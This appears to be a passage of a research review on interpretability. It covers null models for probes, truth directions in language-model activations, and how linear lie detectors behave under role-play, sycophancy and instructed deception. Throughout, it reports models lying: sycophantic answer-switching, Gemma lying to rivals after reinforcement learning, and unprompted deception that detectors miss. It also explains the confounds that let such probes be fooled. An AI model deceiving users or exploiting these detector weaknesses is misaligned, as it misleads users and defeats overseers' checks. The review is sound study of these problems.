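Stability can still be an artefact of the method. Balagansky and colleagues reported that SAE latents from adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models could be matched. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that these SAEs had all started from the same random seed. If latents stay near their starting directions, as the soft-frozen baseline suggests they may, some would match even if the layers represented different things. The agreement between layers therefore needs checking with SAEs that start from different seeds.

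### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many places at once. With 10,000 tests and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, about ten will look significant by chance.

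Correcting for the number of tests also removes the simplest false findings in random neural networks. But it doesn't help when a probe beats chance by a large, statistically significant margin because the information is already in the text. The paper therefore proposes treating an interpretability finding as a statistical hypothesis and testing it against a null model.

The researcher first chooses a score *T*, such as a probe's accuracy, and measures it on the trained network. She then constructs *B* null models, runs the whole method again on each and counts how many score at least as high. The p-value, the probability of such a high score if the null hypothesis is true, is estimated as

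*p* = (1 + number of null models scoring at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none of 20 does, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 random networks can be enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Three probing experiments, each with 100 randomised networks, show how much a probe's apparent success depends on the baseline. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT easily beat random guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised networks. The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, using randomised networks that kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation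 in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers but rose slightly after the trained ones, so the last trained layers clearly beat the randomised networks.

Information can be present in a network even when a result doesn't beat the null. For example, part-of-speech information was available in most of BERT's layers, but much of it was already in the token embeddings and survived random processing. Several incompatible explanations can all do better on a trained network than on random ones, so a significant result doesn't settle which explanation is right. Causal methods need null models too, because researchers can sometimes fit a causal map to a random network.

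The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, from this requirement. That is sensible as long as people don't later cite exploratory results as confirmed.

### Choosing a null model

A null model should lack the claimed computation but otherwise be as similar as possible to the real system, so the right null model depends on the exact claim.

| Null model | What it preserves | What a better score on the real network supports |
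|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained activations | The activations predict the concept better than chance |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the text | Training made the concept easier to read |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also what the embeddings learned | The trained layers add to the embeddings |
| One random block | All the other blocks | Training that block made a difference |
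| An earlier checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | Later training strengthened the finding |
| Randomly rotated activations | All linearly decodable information | The finding depends on the individual neurons |

Shuffled labels are too weak a null for claims about learning, because a probe on an untrained network can outperform them if the words in a review reveal its sentiment. Rotated activations are too strong a null for a claim that sentiment is decodable. Rotating a linear probe's weights in the same way gives identical predictions, so the probe can't be expected to do better on the original activations. Rotation is a suitable null for a claim that single neurons are special. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that random directions in BERT yielded patterns as readily as neurons did.

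In the place-name experiment, a null that keeps the trained embeddings is appropriate for testing whether Pythia's layers add geographical information. It is too strong for testing whether Pythia learned geography at all, because the embeddings were also learned in training.

A null can also differ from the real system in ways unrelated to the claim. Heap and colleagues found that networks with their original starting weights resembled the trained networks less than the re-randomised ones did, probably because training changes the overall size of the weights. Using only the starting weights as the null would have made some scores look more sensitive to learning than they were. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), SAEs with random decoders had more active latents and reconstructed activations worse than the trained SAEs in every setting, which could partly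 explain a difference in the results. The random dictionary in the matching study had nearly the same average number of active features as the SAE, but their distribution was different. Half of the dictionary's codes had 50 or fewer active features, against an average of more than 120, and 11% of its features were never active in the calibration sample.

Null models can sometimes also address a known confound. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested whether models trained on biological data represent which genes regulate which others. The weakest null shuffled the numbers in the gene representations. A stricter one grouped pairs of genes by how strongly their activity was correlated, then shuffled the regulation labels within each group. If the model's result exceeds the stricter null, correlated activity is unlikely to explain the whole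 result. But regulation can cause correlated activity, so this null may also remove part of the effect the researchers are looking for. The strictest test required a result to exceed the highest threshold set by any of the nulls. This guards well against false discoveries, but a real finding will fail if one of the nulls is too strong for the claim.

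## Truth directions across kinds of statement

Training puts information about truth into a language model's activations. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. On held-out statements, the probes had an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random ones. A truth direction is a direction in the activations that separates true from false statements. Researchers disagree about whether one direction works for every kind of statement. Even if one does, the model might not use it.

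### Early claims and the problem of negation

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without labelling any statements as true or false. They used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so a probe's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), they showed that models represent whether a statement is factual even when they answer incorrectly. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about several subjects and found that they also worked on another subject. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported truth directions that carried over between topics and sentence structures.

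Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes on negated statements. Accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). A shared confound would explain the drop. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but both name a city and its country. A probe that detects only whether the city and country belong together is right on every affirmative sentence and wrong on every negated one.

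In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed that language models represent truth along two directions. The first separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. True statements score higher than false ones along the second direction when the statements are affirmative, and lower when they are negated.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a truth direction to affirmative facts in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. On new facts, it had an AUROC of 0.981 for affirmative sentences but 0.079 for negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated sentences above true ones. The truth direction for negated sentences had a cosine similarity of −0.415 with the affirmative one. Adding the two directions gave a general direction with an AUROC of 0.954 on negated facts. If the two are equally long, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.54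 with each, so it can separate true from false sentences of both kinds even though the original directions point partly in opposite directions.

The result also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10 but did well from the middle layers on. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing.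 Someone who tested only layer 7 would conclude that this model has no general truth direction for simple facts, but would conclude the opposite from layer 25 alone.

### Agreement and disagreement across tasks

Bao and colleagues attributed the negation failures to weak models rather than weak probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones for six topics. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar for claiming that a model represents truth consistently. They also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the general truth direction was only partly formed in the instruction-tuned version. Some of the difference between models may therefore depend on how far each had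 processed the statement by the chosen layer.

Their probes also transferred from simple statements to other formats, including exam questions, trivia and summaries of news articles. On trivia, the best-calibrated probe accepted 80% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. Of the accepted answers, 64% were correct, compared with 55% of all the model's answers. The signal therefore carries over to a considerably different format, although more than a third of the accepted answers were wrong.

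Azizian and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that models have several "geometries of truth" that are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent". They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among the general-knowledge sets but mostly failed between those sets and biology or mathematics. A probe trained on six sets did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and so did the best weighted sum they found of the other six probes.

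The transfer failures support this conclusion better than the geometry does. Azizian and colleagues describe directions with a cosine below 0.5 as near-orthogonal. But two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a value of 0.4 would be a substantial overlap. They also found that a probe trained on all seven sets did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes. They took this as evidence of orthogonality because overlapping directions would interfere when added, but seven copies of the same direction would also add without interference. The comparison does suggest that a probe trained on many tasks can be little more than a sum of separate ones.

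Six training sets may also have been too few. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which transfer improved with training on more than 40 datasets. The label matters too, because whether a model's own answer is correct may depend on how hard the question is or how confident the model is. A probe for correct answers may therefore differ from one for true statements written by other people.

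Poulis and colleagues found that changing the prompt can also change the truth direction. They compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular in some layers. The question also improved transfer between tasks. At layer 25, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

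Probes transferred less well to harder statements. One task was to judge claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on this task, while one trained on the five-city lists had 0.82. The information was therefore present, but not along the direction the first probe had learned. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.

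### Typos, rewording and translation

When a probe fails on new material, the model may still separate true from false statements, but along a different direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this ambiguity by training and testing new probes on each altered version of a dataset. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged clauses to sound like Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

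Haller and colleagues found that probes easily separated true from false in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct when simple statements kept their original wording, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as typos, punctuation and rearranged clauses raised perplexity, and they found declines across ten models from four families. They call this a collapse, but they summarise it mainly by the slope of the decline, which doesn't show how close the probes came to chance. Translation reduced the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so unusual wording doesn't fully explain the decline.

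Negation did not reduce the AUROC of the retrained non-linear probes, which suggests that the original failure on negated statements came from the trained probe and not from missing information. But larger models were not always more robust. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, had the steepest decline with these probes, although Bao and colleagues had found the most consistent transfer to negated statements in a model of that size. A model can handle negation consistently and still do poorly on badly typed sentences.

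The decline doesn't show that models ignore their truth directions. Haller and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each statement was true, and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct these judgements got worse even faster than the linear probes did. Both should get worse together if the model uses the information that a probe reads, but they would also do so if the model failed to recognise what a garbled sentence was about.

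### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile these findings. They proposed that a model has truth directions of varying generality at the same time, from directions that work everywhere to directions that work for only one kind of statement. Their datasets covered five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example of a true or acceptable item |
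|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

The first four sets had about 1,200 statements each, half of them false, and the ethical set had 4,000 items. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. For example, one trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

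This is good evidence that the five kinds of statement share something in the activations, but it might not be truth. A language model wrote the true statements for the first four kinds and then turned them into false ones, sometimes by adding "not", so "not" is probably more common in the false statements of all four kinds. Ying and colleagues varied the methods of negation to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that generated data may contain spurious features. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a study of models playing characters, notes that even truth probes that generalise well may track how coherent or likely a text is.

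Ying and colleagues used two further datasets designed to separate truth from things that usually accompany it. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model a science question on its own, then asked it again with a biography of an expert user, such as a physics professor, who stated a preferred answer. They counted the response as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. In the honest comparison, the same user preferred the model's original answer and the model gave it. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting agreement.

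The prompt in the second dataset told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expected false statements instead of true ones, and a true statement counted as a lie because it violated that expectation.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. But a probe trained on all the datasets together, including the lying sets and some existing honesty tests, did about as well on each as the best single-dataset probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it.

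The score of 0.55 means something different for each of the two sets. On the inverted set, the labels count true statements as lies, so a probe that detected literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0. A probe that detected only whether a statement met the user's expectation would have an AUROC of 1. A score near 0.5 therefore shows that the probes detected neither reliably.

In the sycophancy set, it is unclear whether the model lied. A model that changes its answer after hearing from a physics professor may have been persuaded. Llama-70B switched in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it had been less confident. If it had come to believe the new answer, it would believe what it said in both the supposedly dishonest and the honest cases, so a perfect probe for belief would score near chance at telling them apart. Some other difference would then explain why a probe trained on this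 dataset could separate them.

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, also seems to affect truth directions. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version. In Llama-8B, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. In two Qwen models, the directions moved apart similarly only when the probes were trained with a stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation). These results fit the idea that post-training moves the direction for sycophancy away from those for other kinds of untruth, but they don't show that this change makes chat models more sycophantic.

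### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe that reads only literal truth cannot do well on both the ordinary and the inverted data. If it ranks true statements above false ones equally well in both, an AUROC of 0.9 on the ordinary data implies 0.1 on the inverted data. Adding a signal for which dataset a statement comes from doesn't help, because in a linear probe this shifts every score in a dataset equally. Joint training succeeds, so the activations must contain something more, such as a feature for whether a statement meets expectations or separate truth features for the two situations.

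Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, examined this problem with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true number is always the same as the answer the model should give, so a probe trained on these conversations could be reading either, as in the exclamation-mark example with *q* = 1.

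In conversations with rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth. After reinforcement learning, Gemma-2-9B lied in every rival conversation Jayabahu evaluated. A probe trained only on conversations with allies predicted the true number in rival conversations with an AUROC of 0.006 in the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same test conversations. The model had therefore not lost information about the truth, and the first probe's near-zero score could not have demonstrated such a loss.

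A probe's perfect accuracy in training also didn't determine how it would perform on conversations with rivals. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe that came from that prompt with one that came from a reference prompt. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same rival conversations the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

The second probe for Gemma also had about twice as much training data, so the difference isn't due only to separating the two labels. Because the prompt contains the secret number, the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. The experiment is better evidence about ambiguous training data than about how models represent truth when they have to work out whether a statement is true.

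### Comparing directions by their scores

Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts very closely how well a probe transfers. Ordinary cosine similarity gives equal weight to all 8,192 dimensions of Llama-70B's activations, although most of the variation lies in fewer than 100. Their alternative, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights the directions by the covariance Σ of the test data:

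cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √[(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A)(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)].

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated in the data, with variances of 100 and 1. The probes' ordinary cosine is −0.8, but their weighted cosine is 91/109, or 0.83. The probes will usually agree because they give the same weight to the first coordinate, which varies much more than the second.

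Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure predicted the AUROC on the new dataset with an *R*² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. This result weakens the argument from near-orthogonal directions. For example, definitional and empirical truth had an ordinary cosine near zero, but transfer between them was almost perfect. The result doesn't undermine the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

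The value of 0.98 is less remarkable than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will usually do well too. The measure explains why ordinary cosines mislead, but it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the test domain. Researchers therefore can't use it to predict whether a lie detector will work on a kind of lie for which they have no examples.

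### One direction for two separate variables

A direction can be general without corresponding to any single variable in the model. In the earlier example, the sum of the features *u* and *v* worked in both contexts, although each feature worked in only one. Now suppose that both features really represent truth, one along an axis *e*₁ in domain 1 and the other along a perpendicular axis *e*₂ in domain 2. The averages (2 for true statements, −2 for false ones) and the noise are the same as before.

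A probe for domain 1 that reads *e*₁ has an AUROC of 0.998 in that domain but 0.5 in domain 2. The direction (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/√2 has an AUROC of 0.977 in both. A researcher who trains a probe on both domains will find this direction and might call it a general representation of truth, although the model only has two separate representations, one for each domain.

The example fits Ying and colleagues' results for sycophancy, where single-domain probes mostly failed and joint training succeeded. It doesn't fit the results for the five kinds of truth. If the axes were completely separate, a probe trained on definitions would have been at chance on empirical facts. It wasn't, so definitions and empirical facts must share a direction or a confound.

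Ying and colleagues also looked for domain-specific directions by removing general ones. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. Probes then trained on a single domain still worked well on that domain but were near chance on the others. This is evidence that some information about truth is specific to each domain, but it doesn't show whether the general directions they removed were variables in the model or sums like the one in the example. They suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output.

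### Steering along general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-8B with 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, a set of questions with checked answers. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and calculated

*D* = log *P*(correct answer) − log *P*(wrong answer).

They then added −2 times a truth direction to the output of the MLP block in layer 15 and measured the change in *D*. A positive change means the model favoured the correct answer more strongly.

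The domain-specific directions raised *D* by an average of 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, reaching about +0.10 and −0.11 for the tenth of questions on which the model was most confident. The domain-specific directions that were effective mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

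These effects are small. If a model initially favours the correct answer by 9 to 1, that answer has 90% of the combined probability. A change of +0.05 raises this to 90.4%, and a change of −0.07 lowers it to 89.4%. Ying and colleagues report that the interventions altered confidence but did not reliably change answers. They give no margin of error for the two averages and describe no comparison with random directions of the same size, which would help show whether the changes have anything to do with truth.

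The steering test also used a much smaller model than the 70-billion-parameter one used for most of the probing, although probes transferred in a similar pattern in both. All the questions were factual, which favours specific directions trained on facts. The general direction came from data that included sycophancy, so it may have mixed sycophancy with factual truth. It could still have helped on sycophancy questions, which the test did not include.

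In the two-axis example, the general direction should have a weaker effect than the specific direction, but not a reversed one. If the model uses only *e*₁ in domain 1, steering by one unit along (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/√2 moves the activation by 0.71 units along *e*₁, and the movement along *e*₂ should make no difference. If the response is proportional to the change, the general direction should have about 71% of the specific direction's effect, or +0.035 instead of +0.05. An equal sum of ten such axes would still have a positive effect, about 32% of the specific direction's, so the negative result needs a further explanation.

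Sycophancy is a plausible one. Suppose the general direction is an equal mixture of a factual direction, which changes *D* by +0.05, and a sycophancy direction. For the mixture to change *D* by −0.07, the sycophancy direction would have to change it by about −0.15. Ying and colleagues report that the sycophancy direction hurt more than the general one, as this explanation requires. Refitting the general direction without sycophancy data would test the explanation further. If the effect became positive, the mixture was probably responsible.

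Another possibility is that a probe's direction partly serves to cancel noise. Let the activation be (*s* + *n*, *n*), where *s* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *n* is noise unrelated to truth. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers *s* exactly, so a probe can read truth perfectly along (1, −1). But adding this direction to the activations to steer the model also lowers the second coordinate, which could have unwanted effects because the model might use that coordinate for something else.

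Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones avoids this problem here, because the noise averages out and leaves only the first coordinate. Marks and Tegmark used directions of this kind in their earlier interventions, and Bao and colleagues report that the effects were large. This is some evidence that models use truth directions for simple factual statements. There is no comparable evidence for the direction that Ying and colleagues found by training on all their domains, although it separates true from false more widely than any of the others.

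## Lie detectors when the model plays a role

Sycophancy and inverted expectations change what a user expects to hear. Researchers can also change the model's role through its system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). As a helpful assistant, Llama 3.3 70B answers that the 1969 Moon landing happened. When its system prompt is "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", it answers that the government faked the landing on a Hollywood set.

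Many lie detectors for language models are probes that predict from the activations whether a reply is honest. They take very little compute to run and might catch lies that look normal in the text. Part of the evidence for them is that they work on several kinds of lie. Role-play can test how strong that evidence is, because it separates truth from things that usually accompany it when a model speaks as an assistant.

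### Fifteen characters who deny the facts

For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five are real types of people, such as an astrologer; five come from fiction, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books; and five come from history, such as an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. The models answered yes-or-no questions once as a helpful assistant and once in character. The researchers kept the 1,486 questions that every model answered correctly as an assistant and falsely in character, which gave 8,916 responses.

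They then tested eight linear probes from earlier work and a version of one that they had adapted to chat. On Llama, six of the nine had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, averaged over the characters. But every true answer came after the assistant prompt and every false answer after a character prompt, so a probe that detected only the prompt would have scored 1. The characters covered astrology, medieval medicine and *Star Trek*, but this variety does not rule out that the probes detected only the prompt. In the terms of the exclamation-mark example, *q* was 1 for all fifteen characters, and adding a sixteenth of the same kind would not have ruled it out either.

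Some of the probes' training data have the same flaw. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows an example pair from one such dataset. Both members contain the same unfinished fact about Pluto, and they differ only in whether the system prompt calls the assistant honest or deceptive. The probe reads only the tokens of the reply, but attention heads can carry information from the prompt to those tokens.

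Another study shows that a high score can mislead when most of the lies follow an instruction. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 at separating truthful replies from deceptive ones when a prompt had told the model to deceive, but 0.53 to 0.72 when the model deceived without such a prompt. Only 9% of the smaller model's deceptive replies and 4% of the larger model's were unprompted, so the failure on those replies would barely have lowered an overall score. The unprompted lies may also have been harder to detect for reasons other than the missing instruction.

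### One prompt for both answers

To remove the clue in the system prompt, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the same character prompt. They followed the conspiracy theorist's prompt with either the false answer or the true one that the model had given as an assistant, as if the model had produced it in character. As a control, they also put both answers after the assistant prompt. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

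| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Character prompt for both | Assistant prompt for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 |
| The same facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
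| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 |

A probe that detected only the system prompt would have scored 0.5 in the middle column. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.328, so it must also have responded to something negatively correlated with the truth. With the assistant prompt, it ranked the same pairs of sentences almost perfectly. This control also shows that a probe doesn't fail merely because the model would not have written one of the answers in that setting.

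The scores of the four probes whose training contrasted honest with deceptive instructions or roles fell by 0.10 to 0.57. Two other probes had done well in the first test. One, trained on facts in a chat, stayed stable except on Gemma 4, where its score fell from 0.672 to 0.215. The other stayed stable and scored at least 0.885 in all three models, both with separate prompts and with a shared character prompt. It was trained on DolusChat, a dataset whose true and false replies follow the same system prompt and user message. This suggests that training data should have the same prompts for both labels, although DolusChat is also by far the largest training set, with 129,776 responses.

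Even with the shared prompt, a lie detector could use style as a clue, because the model wrote every true answer as an assistant and every false one in character. The true answer about the Moon landing refers to evidence and expert consensus, while the false one begins "It's obvious". Testing a classifier that uses only the text of the answers could show how much this difference in style helps.

### Truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

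When a model speaks as an assistant, its true answers are usually also more likely, consistent with the beliefs of the character it is playing and consistent with its instructions. Under the shared character prompt, the true answer is less likely, contradicts the character's beliefs and violates the instruction to play the character. Von Klinski and colleagues built three further datasets to test separately whether lie detectors track likelihood, the character's beliefs or instruction-following instead of truth.

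| Rival to truth | Situation | True reply | False reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | In a long game, the model has nearly always answered falsely and won a point for it. The next question is whether 11 is prime. | Yes | No |
| Character's belief | The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may answer either way. | 42 | 13 |
| Obedience to an instruction | The answer to 7 + 6 must be in square brackets. | (13) | [11] |

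In other items of the last test, the instruction specifies parentheses and the brackets are swapped, so bracket shape doesn't indicate the answer.

Some earlier probes passed the first two tests on Llama. The "Did you lie?" probe, for example, scored 1.000 on likelihood and 0.993 on the character's belief. On obedience, however, eight of the nine scored between 0.032 and 0.393. The exception, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, scored 0.956 on obedience but only 0.196 on likelihood and 0.000 on the character's belief. Reversing its output to fix those two scores would have lowered its obedience score to 0.044.

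Truth and obedience are opposites on the last test, as truth and the prescribed answer were for rivals in Jayabahu's game, so an AUROC of 0.07 for truth is also an AUROC of 0.93 for obedience. The probe may still respond to whether the sum is correct. Suppose that a correct sum adds *a* to the probe's score and the correct brackets add *b*. The test compares (13), which scores *a*, with [11], which scores *b*, so a low AUROC shows only that *b* is usually larger than *a*. Including [13] and (11) would make it possible to estimate both.

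The likelihood test has a different weakness. Its prompt states the correct answer before the model replies, so a probe could pass by detecting whether the reply matches the prompt, without using any knowledge of prime numbers.

Von Klinski and colleagues think these rival explanations at least partly account for the failures under a shared character prompt. The evidence from Llama for the obedience explanation is weak. The DolusChat probe had the lowest score of all on the bracket test, 0.032, but the highest of the earlier probes under the shared character prompt. The rank correlation between the two scores across the nine probes is about −0.2. Following a format and staying in character may be different kinds of obedience.

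Probes on the Gemma models also often failed on obedience, though less uniformly. On Gemma 3, seven of the nine probes fell below chance, but the DolusChat probe scored 0.989. On Gemma 4, four fell below chance. The "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests on Gemma 4, with scores of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990, but scored only 0.171 under the shared character prompt. As von Klinski and colleagues conclude, there are probably further confounds nobody has identified. The follow-up question may be one, because a model still playing a flat-earther might treat "Did you lie?" as a question to the character, for whom saying the Earth is round would be the lie.

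### A probe trained on conflicting instructions

Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe. Like the chat-facts probe, it was trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, some of them negated. They added statements about the symbols of chemical elements, and questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to everything, the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, and the training data contain both "Yes", labelled honest, and "No", labelled deceptive. The models assigned more than 99% of the probability to the false answer, so the true answer to these questions was both unlikely and contrary to the instruction.

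On Llama, the new probe scored 1.000 on all three tests. These scores are hardly independent evidence, because the probe's training data were designed to separate truth from likelihood and obedience. Its score of 0.976 under the shared character prompt is more important, because its training data contained no such characters and its training answers were much simpler. It scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4.

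Even that evidence is not fully independent. The researchers designed the probe in response to failures on the same role-play data, and some of its training examples also put a true and a false answer after a prompt that favours the false one. Role-play data that didn't influence the probe's design would be a better test.

Conflicting instructions also account for only part of the improvement on Llama. The original plain-text probe scored 0.607 under the shared character prompt. Reading the activation at the marker that ends the reply, instead of at the last token of the statement, raised the score to 0.898. Adding the chat format lowered it slightly to 0.885, and adding the conflicting instructions then raised it to about 0.975. On Gemma 4, the chat-facts probe scored 0.215 and the new one scored 0.988, a much larger gap, so the conflicting instructions probably mattered more there.

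The new probe did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 for the wizard. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. The labels are also debatable. Ying and colleagues labeled the claim that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor as true, whereas the role-play data label a wizard's belief in winged horses as false.

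### Whose belief makes a statement a lie

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Von Klinski and colleagues treat what the model consistently says as a default assistant, when it has no incentive to lie, as its belief. The conspiracy theorist's answer therefore counts as a lie even though the character believes it. They count it as a lie because the user receives the same misinformation whatever the cause.

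That is a good reason to want a detector of falsehoods, but it doesn't show that a probe following the character's belief has picked up something spurious. The probe may be tracking what the current speaker believes, and the usual definition of lying depends on that belief. If the labels followed the character instead of the assistant, the "Did you lie?" probe's score of 0.171 on Gemma 4 would become 0.829.

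Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) label such answers the opposite way in a position paper from June, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They tested two deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B with replies they considered honest, although many were false. When the model played a medieval peasant, a probe trained on role-play scenarios flagged 96% of the replies as deceptive, while one trained on honest and dishonest instructions flagged 4%. In the study by von Klinski and colleagues, probes with the same two kinds of training scored 0.819 and 0.438, respectively, under the shared character prompt. The two studies therefore broadly agree about what these probes do, but because they label the answers differently, behaviour that counts as a success in one counts as a failure in the other.

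Some errors don't depend on the definition. In one test, the model plays an actor who rehearses a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery. The assistant has no belief about this grandmother, and the actor isn't trying to fool anyone. Both probes still flagged at least 87% of such replies, as they did with sarcasm and with a game called "Wrong Answers Only". They flagged fewer than 36% of replies in which the model played an alien, but that result is harder to interpret because some of those replies may have been true. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

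Whether a model keeps its default belief while it plays a character is partly an empirical question. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They used a truth probe to compare falsehoods the character would have accepted, such as the claim that an invisible aether transmits light, with falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. With a character prompt, the accepted falsehoods scored somewhat higher on the probe than the rejected ones, but did not reach the range of true statements.

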